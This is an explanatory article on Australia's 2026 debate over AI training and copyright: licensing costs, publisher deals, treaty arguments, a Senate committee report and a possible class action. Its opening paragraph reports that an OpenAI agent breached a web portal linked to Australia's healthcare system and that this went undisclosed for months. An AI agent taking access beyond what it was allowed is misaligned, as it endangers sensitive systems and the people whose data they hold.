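Xinhua's account of OpenAI's evidence covers security rather than copyright. In June an OpenAI agent breached a web portal linked to Australia's healthcare system, and nobody disclosed this until September. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the company's apology and supported mandatory reporting of such incidents. Toby Walsh, the AI professor who had doubted that Australia would gain from hosting training, wrote the next day that it was "disappointing that the committee didn't lob a few harder questions" at Kwon.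 *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) reports that when Walsh appeared on 21 October, Senator Jonathon Duniam, the committee's deputy chair, demanded to know why he hadn't sent the committee those questions.

### Is it impossible to license everything?

Jeffrey Bleich, Anthropic's special envoy and a former American ambassador to Australia, told the committee that it was "technically impossible" to license every piece of content needed to train models in Australia. In *Technically impossible*, Neely (2026) replies that "impossible" usually means "expensive for us".

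That fairly describes part of the problem. Suppose one employee could find a website's owner, agree on terms and sign a contract in an hour. Covering the web's roughly 200 million active sites would then take about 110,000 people a full year. At A$60 an hour, the company would spend A$12 billion on staff before paying any owner. Standard licences that owners could accept with a click would cost much less, but someone would still have to reach the owners.

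Offering more money doesn't help when nobody can identify a work's owner. Chan (2026), in *Why are there no copyright class actions*, points out that the author and the owner are often different people, for example because authors often sign their rights over to publishers or record labels. The Mallesons article adds that Australia has no copyright register to search. For an abandoned blog or an anonymous forum post, there may be nobody who can sign a licence. Bleich is right about that material, though the obstacle is legal and practical, not technical.

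The same difficulty gives AI companies some protection, because anyone who sues has to prove ownership, and the owners who are hardest to find are probably the least likely to sue. But a company about to spend billions on a data centre may not want to rely on that protection.

Bleich's statement also leaves open how much content a model needs. Trellis Data, an Australian AI start-up, argues that Australia can build competitive models without weakening copyright. It cites its own profitable model development as proof, according to a Capital Brief report that Neely relays. In 2025, Dave Lemphers, another Australian developer, was building what he called Australia's answer to ChatGPT and also believed developers could train AI to a very high standard without infringing copyright, according to Southern Cross University. But he wanted the government to set up a royalty-collection system, which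 suggests he didn't expect developers to reach every copyright owner individually. Both developers would benefit from a rule that burdens their larger rivals more.

In 2025, researchers trained two small models on the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. The models performed about as well as models of similar size that Meta had released in 2023. So a developer can build a useful model without unlicensed copying, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone could match the best models of late 2026 this way.

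Neely reconciles the views of Bleich and Trellis Data by distinguishing a general-purpose frontier model, for which licensing everything may be impractical, from a narrower commercial model. Whether licensing is practical also depends on what the company wants to copy.

| Material | Whom the company must ask | Can it get licences? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole open web | Owners of up to 200 million sites, many of them unknown | Not in practice |
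| Recorded music and songs | Record labels and collecting societies | Yes, for the works they represent |
| Archives of the main Australian news publishers | Perhaps a dozen organisations | Yes, if they agree on a price |
| Current news for a chatbot's answers | The publishers whose pages it retrieves | Yes, and it can leave out those that refuse |

Gilchrist's evidence fits the last two rows, and Bleich's fits the first. The difficulty of finding the owners of anonymous websites doesn't justify letting a company take the ABC's archive without asking. Parliament could limit an exception to works whose owners a company can't find after a reasonable search. For this to work across millions of sites, companies would have to be allowed to search with software, for example by checking each site for a contact address and licence terms.

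Anthropic may object more to the process than to paying. In July it was reportedly offering a pool of money if there was a simple way to make blanket deals with copyright owners (AdNews, *Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement*, 2026). Collecting societies already provide a way to do this for songs, as APRA AMCOS's *Tech giants delaying AI innovation, says music industry* points out.

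### What AI companies have paid for news

ABC News reported in 2026 that other AI companies had made deals with music publishers, news organisations and other copyright owners, but that Anthropic had not yet. Annabelle Herd, chief executive of the record labels' association ARIA, told the ABC that Anthropic said it would pay for content while pushing for a "sweetheart deal" that cut out the owners.

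One of the largest news deals already covers Australian newspapers. In May 2024 News Corp let OpenAI use current and archived articles from titles including The Australian and Melbourne's Herald Sun. The companies did not publish the prices of this deal or the others in the table, so the values come from press reports.

| Deal | Date | Reported value | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Springer and OpenAI | December 2023 | Tens of millions of euros over three years | Training, and summaries with links in ChatGPT |
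| News Corp and OpenAI | May 2024 | More than US$250m over five years, partly as credits for OpenAI products | Answers in ChatGPT and improving OpenAI's products |
| AFP and Mistral | January 2025 | Not known | Retrieval for Mistral's chatbot, not training |
| The New York Times and Amazon | May 2025 | US$20m to US$25m a year | Training, and summaries and extracts in Amazon's products |

Meta, which had let its Australian news deals for Facebook lapse, has also started paying for news again. In December 2025 it signed agreements with publishers including CNN, Fox News and Le Monde to supply current news to its chatbot.

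These contracts show that AI companies can license news from large publishers. They are less useful for working out what training alone is worth, because a publisher usually sells permission to train together with access to an archive, the right to display extracts and, in effect, a promise not to sue. If American courts decided that training on news was fair use, payments for permission to train would probably shrink, but AI companies would still need fresh articles for their chatbots and the right to display parts of them.

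The payments are small compared with the publishers' other income. The New York Times deal is worth about 1% of the newspaper's annual revenue, and News Corp's is worth less than that. The ABC's budget is roughly A$1.2 billion a year, so 1% would be A$12 million. The comparison is rough because the New York Times publishes mainly behind a paywall and has more readers worldwide. Still, A$12 million is much more than the ABC could expect from an extended levy on a company like the one in the earlier example. Even if the levy applied to all its revenue, that company would have had no reason to pay any publisher more than about A$2.3 million.

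Small publishers can't assume they would get a proportional share. An AI company that has licensed News Corp and the ABC gains little from a local paper's coverage of the same events, although the paper may be the only source on its local council. A collecting society could license many such papers together, so the company wouldn't have to negotiate hundreds of contracts.

### The letters to the Prime Minister

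Organisations from outside Australia sent Albanese three letters in the month after the hearing. They were concerned that an Australian opt-out rule could also apply to foreign works copied in Australia.

In the letter of 19 October, published by the News/Media Alliance (2026), American, European and other publishers and rights holders warn that Australia could become a place "to launder infringement worldwide". A company would train its model under the lenient Australian rule and then sell it in countries with stricter ones. Getty's defeat in London lends the warning some support, because the judge decided that a model trained abroad was not an infringing copy.

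The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) predicted almost the opposite on 2 November. It told Albanese that companies could not export models trained under the proposals to major markets, because those markets prohibit imports of models that infringe copyright. The two warnings can't both be fully right about the same market, because if a country can keep such models out, nobody can use Australia to avoid that country's law. On present evidence the publishers' warning is more plausible, although the European Union's AI Act is meant to make companies respect European opt-outs wherever they train.

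The coalition also says there is no market failure to fix, which is true for large catalogues but not for the open web. Its claim that the proposals would end voluntary licensing is overstated, because AI companies would still need contracts for material that crawlers can't reach.

All 23 members of the Creators' Rights Alliance signed the British letter of 22 October (*Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government*, 2026). They cite LAION-5B, a collection of almost six billion images and captions that developers have used to train image generators, and say that opting out every work and every copy is an insurmountable task. Opting out would take a little less work than that number suggests, because one robots.txt file can cover a million images on the same site. But an illustrator whose pictures appear on hundreds of other people's sites has the same problem as the ABC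 and doesn't have the ABC's lawyers to help.

On 26 October, ARIA released an opinion poll by the firm RedBridge under the headline *Four in five Australians say don't change copyright laws for big tech*. The headline is useful to opponents of the September proposals, but people who oppose changing the law "for big tech" might still support a change that paid artists. ARIA was also campaigning on the issue when it released the poll.

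### Would an opt-out rule breach Australia's treaties?

Both the October publishers and the Digital Creators Coalition say the government's proposals would break international copyright treaties. Their letters list the treaties but hardly explain the argument, which has two main parts.

Under Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention, the enjoyment and exercise of authors' rights "shall not be subject to any formality". Critics of an opt-out rule can stress the word "exercise". A novelist in Toronto would keep her copyright under such a rule, but she couldn't use it to stop an AI company from copying her books in Queensland unless someone had posted a notice in the right form.

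Defenders can point to a similar rule in Berne itself. Article 10bis lets countries allow the press to reproduce newspaper articles on current economic, political or religious topics unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. Critics can reply that this rule needed an explicit provision because the treaty would not otherwise allow it, and that it covers the press, not AI companies.

A free opt-out that an owner can signal in any reasonable way is easier to defend under Berne than compulsory registration, the classic formality that the convention abolished. But a register of works is also one of the better answers to Gilchrist's complaint about copies on other sites. Australia could make registration one of several ways to object, but companies would then have to look for all of them.

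The other part of the argument is the three-step test in Article 9(2). It lets countries permit copying only in "certain special cases", and only if the copying doesn't conflict with a normal exploitation of the work and doesn't unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. The World Trade Organization's TRIPS Agreement, the WIPO Copyright Treaty and the Australia–United States Free Trade Agreement contain similar tests.

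A WTO panel applied the test in 2000 to an American law that let many businesses play broadcast music without paying. The panel rejected the main exemption, which covered most bars and restaurants and nearly half of shops, because it was too broad to be a special case. On that approach, an opt-out rule for all commercial AI training would have difficulty passing the first step because, although its purpose is clear enough, it would cover almost every kind of work. Anthropic's conditional approval would be open to fewer companies, but that helps only a little because each of them could copy nearly everything.

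At the second step, the panel asked whether the free use competed with the ways owners normally earn money from the right, including ways likely to become important. News Corp and the New York Times now earn money from AI training licences, so training on news for free plausibly conflicts with normal exploitation. The conflict is much harder to see for an anonymous forum post that nobody could have licensed. Bleich's point about the open web therefore supports a narrow exception, but each new publisher deal makes a broad one harder to defend.

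The best reply is that owners who want to sell licences can still do so under an opt-out rule. The ABC, for example, could block ClaudeBot and offer Anthropic a licence. This works for a publisher that knows the rule and controls its material. If pirate copies of the Toronto novelist's books are on sites she can't change, an opt-out works for her only if the law also bars companies from training on those copies.

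Payment matters at the third step, but it couldn't save a rule that had already failed one of the first two. The diplomats who adopted the test in 1967 gave the example of businesses making fairly large numbers of photocopies, which they thought might not unreasonably prejudice authors who received fair payment. A licence fee shared among the owners whose works a company used would therefore count in Australia's favour. General investment in the arts, which Anthropic said it was open to considering, would count for much less.

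Supporters of an exception can point to other members of the same treaties that have one. The European Union has had its opt-out rule since 2019. Japan adopted an exception in 2018 that allows copying for data analysis unless it unreasonably prejudices the owner's interests. Singapore's 2021 law doesn't let owners opt out, even by contract, although the user must have lawful access to the work. No government is known to have challenged any of these before the WTO. These laws make it difficult to argue that every exception for AI training is illegal, but the lack of a challenge doesn't prove that they are lawful, since governments have many reasons not to sue each other.

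The coalition counters that more governments have rejected such changes than have adopted them, and names Chile, Colombia, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. A government can reject a policy without thinking it illegal, so these rejections are mainly evidence about politics.

The two trade agreement arguments in the letters are more specific. The publishers cite an owner's right to transfer copyright freely and separately. An opt-out wouldn't stop owners from selling their rights, though it would reduce what buyers paid for them. The coalition makes a stronger argument, objecting as the July letter did to a fund that pays only Australians, but this time under the trade agreement. The government could avoid that problem by paying foreign owners too, but the money would then be shared among many more owners.

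Publishers couldn't enforce any of this themselves. Australian courts apply Australian statutes even when they conflict with a treaty, so another government would have to bring a complaint. The US government seems unlikely to complain about a free opt-out that American AI companies want. In July 2025 President Trump said AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article or book their models learned from. India, which the coalition cites as an example, considered a statutory licence under which AI companies would pay without needing consent, but did not proceed after opposition from the US government, the creative industries and the technology sector. American pressure might therefore be a bigger obstacle to making AI companies pay than to letting them train for free.

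Losing a case might also have few consequences for Australia. The United States never amended the music exemption that the WTO panel rejected in 2000. It paid about US$3.3 million to settle three years of the dispute.

### The position in early December

The committee sent Albanese a letter with its early advice on 12 October. It recommended a review of copyright settings, and that companies give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. Duniam said copyright owners needed both control and compensation. AAP's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) describes a dispute over the letter, in which the government was accused of vetting an independent inquiry's advice.

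The final report followed on 24 November. According to Bansal, the committee used Recommendation 31 to ask the government to make it "easier and fairer" for owners and creators to be paid by companies that train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that don't comply. It also recommended transparency about training data and protection against AI-generated likenesses. The committee supported developing frontier AI training in Australia, with conditions on the companies, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*.

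The report doesn't explain how the payment would work. A voluntary licence, a compulsory one and an extended collective licence could all make payment easier, but only the voluntary licence requires a company to ask the owner first. The recommendation's wording also leaves out the overseas training that the committee complained about in October. If the rule covered only language models, it would also exclude many image and music generators.

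A transparency duty could be more immediately useful to the ABC than the payment mechanism, because it could supply the evidence Gilchrist said the broadcaster lacked. Its usefulness would again depend largely on whether it applied to every company that sells AI in Australia or only to those that train it there.

Labor and the Coalition backed a new way to pay artists, according to Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026). Together they can pass a bill without the Greens. Their agreement may not survive the drafting, since the Coalition's Michaelia Cash had attacked the September proposals because they would let companies train AI without consent. The music industry still opposed any change to copyright law. APRA AMCOS's *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026) welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control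 of their work, but that does not mean it supported a new payment scheme.

The courts may become involved before Parliament acts. On 20 November Shine Lawyers, a large Australian firm that represents claimants, opened an investigation into a possible class action. Bansal lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic among the companies the firm is considering. At this stage the firm is only looking for claimants and evidence. Nobody has brought a copyright class action in Australia like the American ones against AI developers, partly because it is hard to prove who owns thousands of works. The claimants would also have to show that the infringement took place in Australia.

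A payment scheme might not end such claims, because it could apply only to future training and leave owners free to sue over earlier copying. If Parliament tried to cancel those claims, owners would probably argue that it was taking their property without the "just terms" that the Constitution requires.

Bansal reports that the government was still consulting in early December and expected to release draft legislation in early 2027. According to Dynamic Business, Albanese had announced mandatory AI safety and security protections on 10 November, but those deal with a different problem. The News Bargaining Incentive still excluded services that rely mainly on language models. No bill to extend it to AI companies had become public, and neither had any licence between the ABC and Anthropic.
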